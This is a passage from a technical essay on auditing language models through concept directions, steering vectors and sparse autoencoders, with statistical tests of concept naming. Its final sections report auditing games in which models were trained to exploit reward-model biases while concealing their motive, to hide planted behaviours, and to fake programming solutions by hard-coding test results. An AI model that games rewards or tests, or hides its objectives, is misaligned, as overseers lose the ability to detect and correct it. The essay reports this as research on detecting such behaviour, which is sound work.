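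The essay's main example is a bird classifier with 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones. Its accuracy was 73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model designed not to leak, and the two models detected the named concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the non-leaky model did. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

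This is good evidence that corrections can still work when extra information is present, but weaker evidence that leakage is harmless for an audit. The classifier in the example has a separate place for unnamed information, so it supports adding an unnamed channel more than putting extra content into a named score. When a model predicts only from rounded concept scores, those scores completely explain the last step, though they don't predict the outcome very well. This is an exception to the essay's claim that a model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions, even without leakage.

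Espinosa Zarlenga treats concerns about fairness and misleading correlations as legitimate, but sets them aside because they apply to neural networks generally. An auditor can't set them aside, and our sports score raises them. The two sides of the dispute are still partly compatible, because a model could have strict named scores, as Almudévar and colleagues want, and put the missing information in a separate channel.

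### What a separate channel changes

With a side channel, CREAM's accuracy on the clothing pictures rose from 57.1 to 92.4 per cent, almost the same as the unrestricted classifier's. The channel's output varied most for items that the concepts couldn't identify, such as shirts and T-shirts. It was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts could identify.

The model may ignore the concepts and use the side channel for everything. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switch off the whole channel at random during training, and measure the concepts' share of the improvement over guessing. Suppose the concepts alone raise accuracy by 14 points over guessing, the side channel alone by 10, and both together by 20. The concepts add 14 points on their own and 10 when added to the side channel, an average of 12, so their share is 12/20, or 60 per cent. (The actual measure uses prediction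 loss instead of accuracy.) They recommend a share above 50 per cent. When the share was close to zero, correcting concepts had no effect.

The number of unnamed variables also matters. In Marcou and colleagues' bird test, a model with 20 unnamed variables responded to concept corrections after ordinary training. With 500, the model's accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. Adding a loss like Espinosa Zarlenga's made the larger model respond almost as well as the smaller one.

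Marcou and colleagues also address cases where the unnamed variables contain information about a named concept. If the side channel, which holds the unnamed variables, also encodes that a post is about sports, correcting the sports score leaves that copy unchanged. Their model learns how the named and unnamed variables vary together, then updates the unnamed ones after a correction. For example, if a concept score and an unnamed variable both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the unnamed variable by 1. Their main comparisons vary the training loss and the size of the side channel, so they don't show how much this updating contributes.

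If the editor's preference for men ended up in the side channel, the report would show only that something other than sports had affected the decision. That is still more accurate than attributing the whole decision to a sports score.

### Several meanings in one steering vector

The measurements of leakage so far all come from image models. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in language models, for directions built after training. A difference-in-means direction can combine several meanings under one name, even though it is not trained to predict an outcome.

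They built one direction by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with general instructions and answers, and another by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. They used two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To split a direction into components, they paired each hidden state from the biomedical or unsafe set with the most similar one from its contrasting set and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. A language model named each feature by comparing answers with and without steering, and further automated checks kept between two and seven features in each case.

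For the main test, the researchers steered the model while it answered 128 general instructions. They used a language model to name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each answer, then measured how similar these names were. A direction that adds the same concept every time scores close to 1. The researchers repeated the test with components from singular value decomposition (SVD), a relative of PCA.

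| Texts | Model and layer | Difference in means | SAE components | SVD components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.384 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
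| Unsafe | Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 0.373 |
| Unsafe | Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.385 |

The components were more consistent than the original direction in seven of the eight cases. At layer 20 of Qwen, for instance, the biomedical direction sometimes added immune signalling, sometimes scientific studies, and once fuel consumption in heavy traffic. Its components separated cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease.

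This kind of mixture doesn't always make a name wrong. Cell signalling, treatment and disease all belong to biomedicine, so a direction with that name should include them. The one exception, the "unsafe" direction at layer 13 of Qwen, was very consistent because it mostly represented cyberattacks, a much narrower concept than its name suggests. A high score therefore shows that a direction has a stable effect, but not that its name is accurate.

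The clearest mismatch was in the "unsafe" directions, which also contained components for refusing requests or calling them illegal. Removing such a component changed the model's behaviour as expected, mainly in the earlier layers. This suggests that the mixture affects the model and isn't just an artifact of the judging model.

Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that more consistent directions exist, not that they have completely broken down what a direction contains. Part of the improvement comes from the filtering, because applying the same checks to randomly chosen differences also raised consistency. Language models named, filtered and scored the components, and no human ratings confirm their judgements. The SAE and SVD components were about equally consistent on average, at 0.40 and 0.41, but often had different names, so the test can't identify one correct set of meanings inside a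 direction.

The results may also depend on how closely the two groups of texts match. Biomedical answers differ from general instructions in subject, style and much else, and a direction computed from them may mix these differences. Scherbakov and colleagues' closely matched stories should reduce this mixing, and applying Hiramatsu and colleagues' test to directions from those stories would measure how much.

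## How is a set of named concepts tested?

A direction can have a sensible name and still be unstable, duplicate another direction in the set, or match what a model has learned no better than an arbitrary direction would. Each problem needs its own test. Eldagla and colleagues ran most of these tests on one set of eleven concepts.

### Eleven concepts and a reward model

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, starts with a finished reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. This model turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden state e with 4,096 entries, then projects e onto one fixed direction, its head, to get a score. Eldagla and colleagues kept the hidden states but replaced the head with a score for each user u:

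e · V(w + dᵤ).

V contains eight learned directions, w is a list of weights that all users share, and dᵤ is the difference between one user's weights and w. Training adjusts all three so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

Setting the individual terms, dᵤ, to zero leaves the population direction, Vw. Community Alignment is a dataset in which people from five countries chose between chatbot answers. On this dataset, the head predicted new choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, and Vw did about 3 percentage points better. Adding the individual terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost everything useful that the method learned is in Vw.

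To find out what Vw rewards, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 550 pairs of answers, each pair differing in one of eleven concepts, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each concept. The table shows each concept direction's cosine similarity to the population direction, the head, and the residual left after subtracting the population direction's component along the head.

| Concept | Population direction | Residual | Head |
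|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.0766 | 0.0696 | 0.2523 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0648 | 0.0511 | 0.4935 |
| Fluency | 0.0616 | 0.0628 | −0.0416 |
| Diversity | 0.0595 | 0.0482 | 0.4083 |
| Formatting | 0.0530 | 0.0430 | 0.3621 |
| Repetition | −0.0411 | −0.0302 | −0.3939 |
| Factuality | 0.0353 | 0.0226 | 0.4574 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0315 | −0.0204 | −0.4007 |
| Safety | 0.0297 | 0.0180 | 0.4235 |
| Values | 0.0295 | 0.0172 | 0.4444 |
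| Creativity | −0.0219 | −0.0113 | −0.3831 |

According to the paper, the first seven concepts align with the population direction more than random directions do, and the first five also align with the residual more than random directions do.

### The random-direction null

The random-direction null is the range of cosines between a given direction and random ones. We can calculate it by rotating the space so that the given direction lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random direction of length one is then that random direction's first entry. The squares of the random direction's n entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 4,096 entries, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 95 per cent of random directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

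Eldagla and colleagues drew 10,000 random directions and used a 5 per cent significance level. Sycophancy should also pass by the formula, since its cosine of −0.0315 has a p-value of 0.044, but they list it among the four concepts that fail. A pass or fail this close to the threshold should count as only weak evidence.

A cosine can be far outside the null distribution and still be small. The population direction's cosine with confidence is 0.0766, almost five standard deviations from zero, yet confidence accounts for only 0.6 per cent (0.0766²) of the population direction's squared length. The two directions are about 4 degrees short of perpendicular. We can detect so small a difference only because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are so close to perpendicular. Their cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.016, compared with 0.58 in three dimensions.

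Because eleven concepts are tested, at least one would pass by chance 43 per cent of the time if the tests were independent and no concept mattered. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5 per cent significance level by eleven, which raises the threshold from 0.031 to 0.044. Five concepts then pass for the population direction and four for the residual, where formatting narrowly fails.

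### A null matched to real hidden states

A more serious problem is that the null draws its directions evenly from the whole space, while real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. The population direction and the concept directions all come from differences between real hidden states, so they can overlap just because they lie largely along the same high-variance directions.

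If nearly all the variation lay in 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions and were equal in each, the cosine between two unrelated directions drawn from it would have a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. The 5 per cent threshold would double to 0.062, and only confidence and helpfulness would pass. With 400 dimensions, the threshold would be 0.098 and nothing would pass.

With a matched null, we don't have to guess this number. We could randomly divide the answers used to build the concepts into two groups of the same sizes as the real ones, then compute the difference in means. Repeating this thousands of times would show how strongly meaningless contrasts align with the population direction. This null is usually stricter because it includes alignment caused by the general shape of the data.

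### Removing what the head already contains

Some of a concept's alignment with the population direction could come from the head, because the population direction overlaps slightly with the head and the head aligns strongly with most of the concepts. That part is the product of the two cosines. The table implies a cosine of about 0.028 between the population direction and the head, and the head's cosine with helpfulness is 0.4935. The head therefore accounts for 0.028 × 0.4935, or about 0.014, of the alignment with helpfulness, which leaves 0.051 for the residual.

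The paper's figures contradict its conclusion that the population direction inherits most of its concept alignment from the head. The residual keeps more than half of the alignment for every concept, and at least 79 per cent for the five that pass. Alignment with fluency increases slightly, because the head points slightly away from fluency.

The same experiment shows that a small cosine can matter. In a separate fit to 200 Community Alignment users, the population direction had a cosine of 0.055 with the head, so the component they shared made up 0.3 per cent of the population direction's squared length. Removing this component lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 66.3 per cent, a loss of a fifth of the direction's advantage over guessing. On PRISM, a second dataset of human preferences, the cosine with the head was 0.012, well within the range expected for random directions, yet the scores from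 the two directions had a correlation of 0.63.

The cosine between two directions doesn't depend on the texts they will be applied to. Suppose hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 along their first entry and 1 along their second, and the entries are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92, because nearly all the variation comes from the first entry, which has the same weight in both directions. The random-direction null therefore can't establish whether a concept affects the predictions. One could test that by removing each concept's component from the population direction and measuring the loss of accuracy, as Eldagla and colleagues did for the head.

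### Split halves

A split-half test divides the data in two, builds a direction from each half and computes the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine means the direction depends heavily on which examples were sampled.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, applied this test to difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts, most of them built from 250 pairs of texts. The average cosine between halves was 0.966 to 0.975 in seven of the eight models tested, but 0.760 in Gemma 2 2B. Henry attributes the lower value to Gemma 2 spreading each concept's pair-by-pair differences over more dimensions than other models do, so that a stable average needs more pairs. Gemma 2 2B still represented the concepts, since probes trained on one half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999.

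The result also depends on what varies between the two fits. Eldagla and colleagues compared fits of the population direction in three ways:

| What differed between the fits | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random starting point | 0.9999 |
| Division into training and test data | 0.865 |
| The people whose choices it used | 0.372 |

The first figure shows only that training gives one result for a given set of data. In the second comparison, the training sets overlapped, which makes the fits more alike. Only the third used separate halves of the 941 users. Even then, scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92, and each half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost equally well. The population direction is therefore reproducible as a way of ranking answers, but much less so as a vector.

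Noise of this kind also lowers the measured concept alignments. If the errors are independent, as assumed for the story directions, a cosine of 0.372 between halves implies that the direction fitted to all the users has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true one. Without the noise, confidence's alignment of 0.077 would be about 0.10, which is still small.

### Rebuilding the directions from another model's text

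A split-half test on one generator's texts can't reveal a pattern that runs through all of them. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues gave the same prompts to a second language model and rebuilt the directions from its answers. They also ran a split-half test on each generator's texts. The last column below gives the lower of the two results.

| Concept | Cosine between generators | Lower split-half cosine |
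|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.981 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.952 |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 |

The mean agreement between generators is 0.667. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because the halves agree much better. For repetition, the two generators' directions point partly in opposite ways, even though the researchers read both sets of texts and found them correct. An auditor who reported that the population direction penalises repetition could therefore find the opposite with another generator.

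The two directions for confidence are 41 degrees apart, but the population direction leans only about 4 degrees towards the one in the main table. When the researchers compared the population direction with the second generator's concepts, the concepts kept the same order, but diversity fell below the null. They recommend naming the generator with each result or averaging a concept's direction over several generators.

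### Why classification can still transfer

These results look much worse than those of Scherbakov and colleagues, whose directions classified another generator's stories almost perfectly. But classification is a more forgiving test than cosine similarity. Suppose one generator's two groups of texts are four standard deviations apart along the direction built from them, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998 if the scores are normally distributed. Along another direction, the distance between the group averages is multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. If the spread within each group stays the same, we get:

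| Cosine between directions | Distance in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.87 | 3.5 | 0.993 |
| 0.667 | 2.7 | 0.970 |
| −0.248 | −1.0 | 0.24 |

Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.87 between generators, which is thus compatible with nearly perfect classification. When they gave both directions the same number of training stories, a direction built from a generator's own stories beat the other generator's by a median AUROC of at most 0.002. Even the average cosine in the reward-model study would allow good classification. But the cosine for repetition is negative, which means that one generator's direction gives the other generator's repetitive answers a lower average score than its non-repetitive ones.

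The studies' results for directions also differ less than the averages suggest. Excluding repetition, the mean cosine in the reward-model study is 0.85, close to the median of 0.87 for the stories. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the directions were constructed. Scherbakov and colleagues had 1,000 closely matched stories for each side of a named contrast, whereas Eldagla and colleagues used about 50 pairs of answers per concept and read the hidden state only at the last token. Because one study tested six concepts and the other 1,036, we can't tell how common failures like repetition are.

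For monitoring, an auditor can use a direction that classifies texts from new generators well, even if its exact angle is uncertain. Good classification isn't enough if the audit relies on the angle itself, as it does when it compares the direction with the population direction.

### Effective rank

The eleven named concepts may not all be distinct. The directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a vector that aligns with one will almost always align with the other.

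Effective rank measures how many distinct directions a set contains. We write the directions as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which show how far the set extends along each of its own principal axes. We then divide each singular value by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If k directions are perpendicular and equally long, each singular value is 1/k of their sum and the effective rank is k. If the directions are identical, the effective rank is 1. The earlier directions for legal language and formal tone have a cosine of 0.6, so their singular values are √1.6 and √0.4, which are two-thirds and one-third of the sum, and the effective rank is 1.89. For the safety and values directions, the effective rank is about 1.36.

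The eleven concepts had an effective rank of 3.48, and the five related to quality had an effective rank of only 1.54. The seven passes out of eleven therefore amount to far fewer than seven separate findings, and false positives would also tend to occur in groups. For a later experiment, Eldagla and colleagues kept only diversity from the quality group and added six style concepts. The resulting set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19.

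We can't tell from a low effective rank why the directions overlap. The model may represent safety and values almost identically, or the generator may have written pairs for both concepts that just contrast a good answer with a bad one. Reading the pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Planted signals

When a test finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the method is too weak. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a positive control, in which they plant a known signal and check whether the method recovers it.

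Eldagla and colleagues added a preference for fluency to both datasets and refitted the model. The resulting population direction had a cosine of 0.98 with the fluency direction on PRISM and 0.996 on Community Alignment. If people had mainly rewarded fluency in the original data, the method should have found a cosine much higher than 0.06.

Because the individual terms had added nothing on the real data, the method was also tested on 60 artificial users to see whether it could detect differences between people. Each user liked some concepts and disliked others. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 answers, because if each had judged answers written for them, a single direction could have predicted the choices from whom each answer was written for. In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices on new prompts, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent.

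In a further test, the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent at the weakest strength they report, which was half the typical distance between the hidden states of two answers. That is still a strong signal, about 32 times as large as the difference between two answers along a random direction, which is typically only 1/64 of its full length. They accept that the method could have missed weaker individual preferences, or ones that the hidden states represent differently.

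### Shuffled labels

The opposite control removes the signal and leaves everything else unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, then refitted the population direction. The refitted direction predicted new choices at chance level, and none of the eleven concepts passed the random-direction null.

The shuffled refit also gives mild support for the null. It used real hidden states, so if their uneven variance often produced large alignments by chance, some concepts would probably have passed. The evidence is limited because the paper reports only one shuffled fit per dataset and the concepts overlap heavily. Repeating the shuffle many times would give a null matched to both the data and the fitting method.

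Shuffled labels alone can be too easy a control. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They named the features from a fixed list, with names such as "bowl grasped" or "arm moving down next". To keep its name, a feature had to be active at least 50 times on new attempts at the task, with the named concept present in at least 90 per cent of those cases. It also had to be active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept was present.

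The table shows how many of 74 concepts could be identified from at least one unit in LingBot-VLA, one of the three models. The ranges cover two training runs for the autoencoder and both signs for the raw entries.

| What the researchers tried to name | Lifting a pot | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 37–39 | 16–23 |
| Raw entries of the hidden state | 22–29 | 12–14 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 |
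| Autoencoder features with shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

Every method, including random directions, looks impressive compared with shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between the hidden states and the concepts, whereas a random direction can pick up a concept that is strongly present. In the part of another model that produces actions, one principal component carried 34 per cent of the variance, and the command to the robot's hand could be read from it perfectly. Thousands of random directions qualified for names there. Comparing the autoencoder with random directions is therefore a better test of whether it found something special. On the bell task, it beat them by a fairly small margin in one of the two training runs.

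### Removing a direction

To find out whether a direction does anything inside the model, researchers can ablate it by subtracting the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length one. With the earlier state h = (3, 1, 2) and formal tone as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2.6 and the new state is (1.44, −1.08, 2). Its projection onto formal tone is zero.

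Henry ablated concept directions in 29 models and measured how much this reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept, defined as the distance between the two groups' average hidden states relative to the spread within each group. The separation fell by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation more than any of ten random directions did in all 472 combinations of concept and model. Henry had excluded another 21 combinations, mostly in the GPT-2 family, in which ablating the concept direction didn't reduce the separation at all.

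The contrast between 66.3 and 0.07 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In a model of width n, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/n of the squared length of any given difference, so removing it does almost nothing when the model is large. Henry doesn't use the ratio of the two effects as a measure of strength, because doubling the model's width doubles it. The comparison also favours the concept direction by construction. Difference in means finds the line along which the group averages differ, so removing that line must make the averages equal at the layer where we computed it.

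The test shows that removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause the effect. But Henry measured hidden states, not what the models wrote, so the test doesn't show that the model's output depends on the concept. Removing one direction also doesn't necessarily remove the concept. On GPT-2, it lowered the AUROC of a probe for the concept from 0.995 to 0.64, but on Gemma 2 2B the AUROC stayed at 0.95.

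Henry's study also shows how an unfair control can produce a false finding. In an earlier version, Henry claimed that his method picked especially good layers for ablation, because they beat control layers at a similar depth in about 94 per cent of cases. But the method removed directions at several layers, some of them deep in the model, while the control removed a direction at only one layer, usually a shallower one. When Henry matched both the number and the depth of the layers, the method won in only 53 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance, and he withdrew the claim.

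Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter comparison in their robot study, though they increased features instead of removing them. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity while the robot moved in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Neither random directions nor other features held at the same multiple raised it by more than 8 percentage points. Other features are a better control than random directions because the model's own activity already varies along them. An equivalent test for a set of named concepts would remove the direction for "urgency" and check that "threat severity" is unaffected.

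In another model, π0.5, the feature named for movement along +x reduced that movement from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the right quantity, since directions from trained probes had the same reversed effect. The name does describe when the feature is active, but an auditor who used it to predict the effect of an intervention would get the direction of movement wrong. These models also see and act, so the reversal may not occur in models that only write text.

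### Reading the examples

A direction can pass all of these tests with the wrong name, because none of them checks the labels on the examples. Henry had 31 people check 180 pairs of texts from the 17-concept study. Only 66 per cent of the pairs clearly showed the concept in one text and not in the other. None of the ten pairs checked for "moral valence" did, because texts meant to be morally neutral were morally bad.

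The pairs produced a direction from bad to good instead of from neutral to morally charged. According to *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper, such pairs still produce a stable direction whose removal affects the model, and automated tests of separation can't detect the mistake. The name "good versus bad" would have fit the direction, and Scherbakov and colleagues would label it that way. Reading even ten pairs per concept takes little work compared with the other tests, and it is the only test here that directly compares the texts with the name.

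### What each test rules out

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random-direction null | The alignment is no stronger than an arbitrary direction's | Both directions merely favour the same high-variance dimensions, or the alignment has little effect |
| Correction for several tests | One concept passed because there were many attempts | The null itself is too easy |
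| Null matched to real hidden states | The general shape of the data produced the alignment | A related concept explains it better |
| Removal of the head's component | The alignment comes only from the original reward model | The remaining alignment has no effect on predictions |
| Split halves | The direction depends on a few examples | All the examples share the same flaw |
| Second generator | One model's writing habits determine the direction | Both generators misunderstand the concept in the same way |
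| High effective rank | Many of the names duplicate one another | The directions are distinct but wrongly named |
| Planted signal | The method misses signals of that kind and strength | It misses weaker signals or ones in another form |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds the result without any real signal | Random directions would do equally well |
| Ablation against random directions | Removing any direction would have the same effect | A neighbouring concept's direction would do the same, or the output doesn't change |
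| People reading the examples | The texts show something other than the name | The direction picks up something else that the texts share |

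## Which approach finds more in an audit?

An auditor can check a model for a known problem, such as flattery, or look for unknown ones. To check for flattery, the auditor can build a direction from labelled texts, then measure how often it misses flattery or wrongly flags it in other texts. The auditor can't run this test for an unknown problem, because nobody can write examples of a problem they haven't thought of.

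Named-concept directions depend on a list of concepts, so they suit checking for those concepts. Latent features, such as the ones that responded to a planted dessert brand, don't need a list, so they may be better for finding concepts that nobody listed.

### Checking for a listed concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared named directions with SAE features on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense. For the concept "river banks", for example, a test text might be about financial banks.

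They also steered the models with each method while the models answered general instructions. The steering score combines a language model's ratings of the answers the same way Scherbakov and colleagues' steering test does. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
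| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The choice of concepts should have favoured the SAEs, because all 500 were names of SAE features. Yet the features detected the concepts they were named after with an AUROC of only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues picked features using the training texts instead of the names, AUROC rose to 0.917, closing 90 per cent of the gap with difference in means. The SAEs therefore usually had a suitable feature, and most of the failure came from the names. Wu and colleagues accept part of this explanation, since the automated names often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. But anyone who has the labelled texts needed to pick a feature can also compute a difference in means, which is simpler and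 slightly more accurate.

The detection scores may be high partly because the task was easy, since counting words alone reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that express a concept and the Gemma models wrote the ordinary texts without it, so vocabulary could also reveal which model wrote a text. When only about 1 per cent of the texts expressed the concept, which is closer to real use, the ranking of the methods barely changed.

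The methods rank differently on steering than on detection. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE features, and every direction in the table steered much worse than a prompt. Scherbakov and colleagues' story directions scored about 1.2 on a similar scale, but their prompts were on the theme of each concept, while the AxBench instructions were general.

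### Later work on SAE steering

If bad names caused much of the SAEs' poor result, better names should improve it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature matched "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, but rarely on such a large share in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, these features scored around 0.6, about the same as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had scored in AxBench. The SAE features in AxBench scored less than 0.2 on the same model.

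Some of this gain comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the old names. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. Simpler tags can't explain the whole gain, because the features now expressed the concept nearly as well as prompting did. But the test used the 50 best matches, so it measures how well one can steer with concepts the SAE happened to learn clearly. The concept an auditor needs may not be among them.

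*From Input to Output* (2026) uses AxBench's concepts but filters out features that seem unlikely to steer well. A language model identifies these features from descriptions of what activates each one and how it affects the output. Averaged over stricter and looser filters, the remaining features scored about 0.17, which is 23.2 per cent higher than the unfiltered average of 0.140. Difference in means had scored 0.178 at the same layer without discarding any concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports better steering in three models after selecting features by their effect on the output. These studies improve the SAEs' steering result, but a direction built from labelled texts still detects a listed concept at least as well as SAEs do.

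### Detecting harmful intent

AxBench's concepts were mostly unrelated to safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which developers do monitor. Their training set had 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training set, such as repeating a text in capitals.

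Smith and colleagues hoped that a classifier restricted to a few SAE features would pick up fewer coincidences in the training data than a linear probe on the full hidden state, and so do better on unfamiliar prompts. The results went the other way:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- The best single feature couldn't even separate the training prompts well.
- About 20 features together worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
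- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This rules out the small number of features as the only cause, and suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The reason is unclear, but the model may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the probe works by combining many related concepts and there is no single feature for the SAE to find.

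The team reduced its work on SAEs after this result and similar ones from other groups, including AxBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise reports that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained failures. In a small example from their own project, SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Few people would think to list "ends in a bracket" as a concept to check. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them. They note that simpler methods might have found the differences too.

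### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test discovery with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden objective into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an investigator had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours, which was to exploit the known errors of reward models.

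*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents so they could repeat the game. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly to search the training data for incriminating passages. Outside auditors often can't obtain that data, and a problem that arises naturally may have no document describing it.

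A single game is also weak evidence about other hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 such behaviours into separate versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then gave the model weaker or stronger training not to admit it. These combinations produced 56 models.

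An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with and without various extra tools, in 16 runs per combination. In each run it then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do besides chatting | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
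| Have the model write the user's messages, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the automatic variation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer the model with an honesty direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use hidden states. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The agent saw the features that were active on 50 general prompts, and those features may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

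SAEs did help with one of the models that were sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with an SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56 models. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

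In another case, the SAE provided a good clue that the agent didn't use. The model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. One active feature's description mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. To discover a behavior, someone has to turn a feature into a hypothesis, and a more capable agent or an experienced human might have done so here.

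The honesty result shows that a named direction can mislead an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues built the direction from the difference between hidden states for honest and dishonest answers. Steering with it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Another direction, which contrasted openings that elicit confessions with ordinary ones, was among the better tools that use hidden states. It beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. A named direction can therefore help uncover a problem even if it is named for something else.

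### Why planted problems may be easier

The size of the gains depended heavily on how the models had learned to misbehave. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6 per cent of runs when it had learned from documents and had only the weaker training in concealment. This tool probably works because it makes the model reproduce the kind of document it learned from, and there may be no such documents if a bad habit arises by accident.

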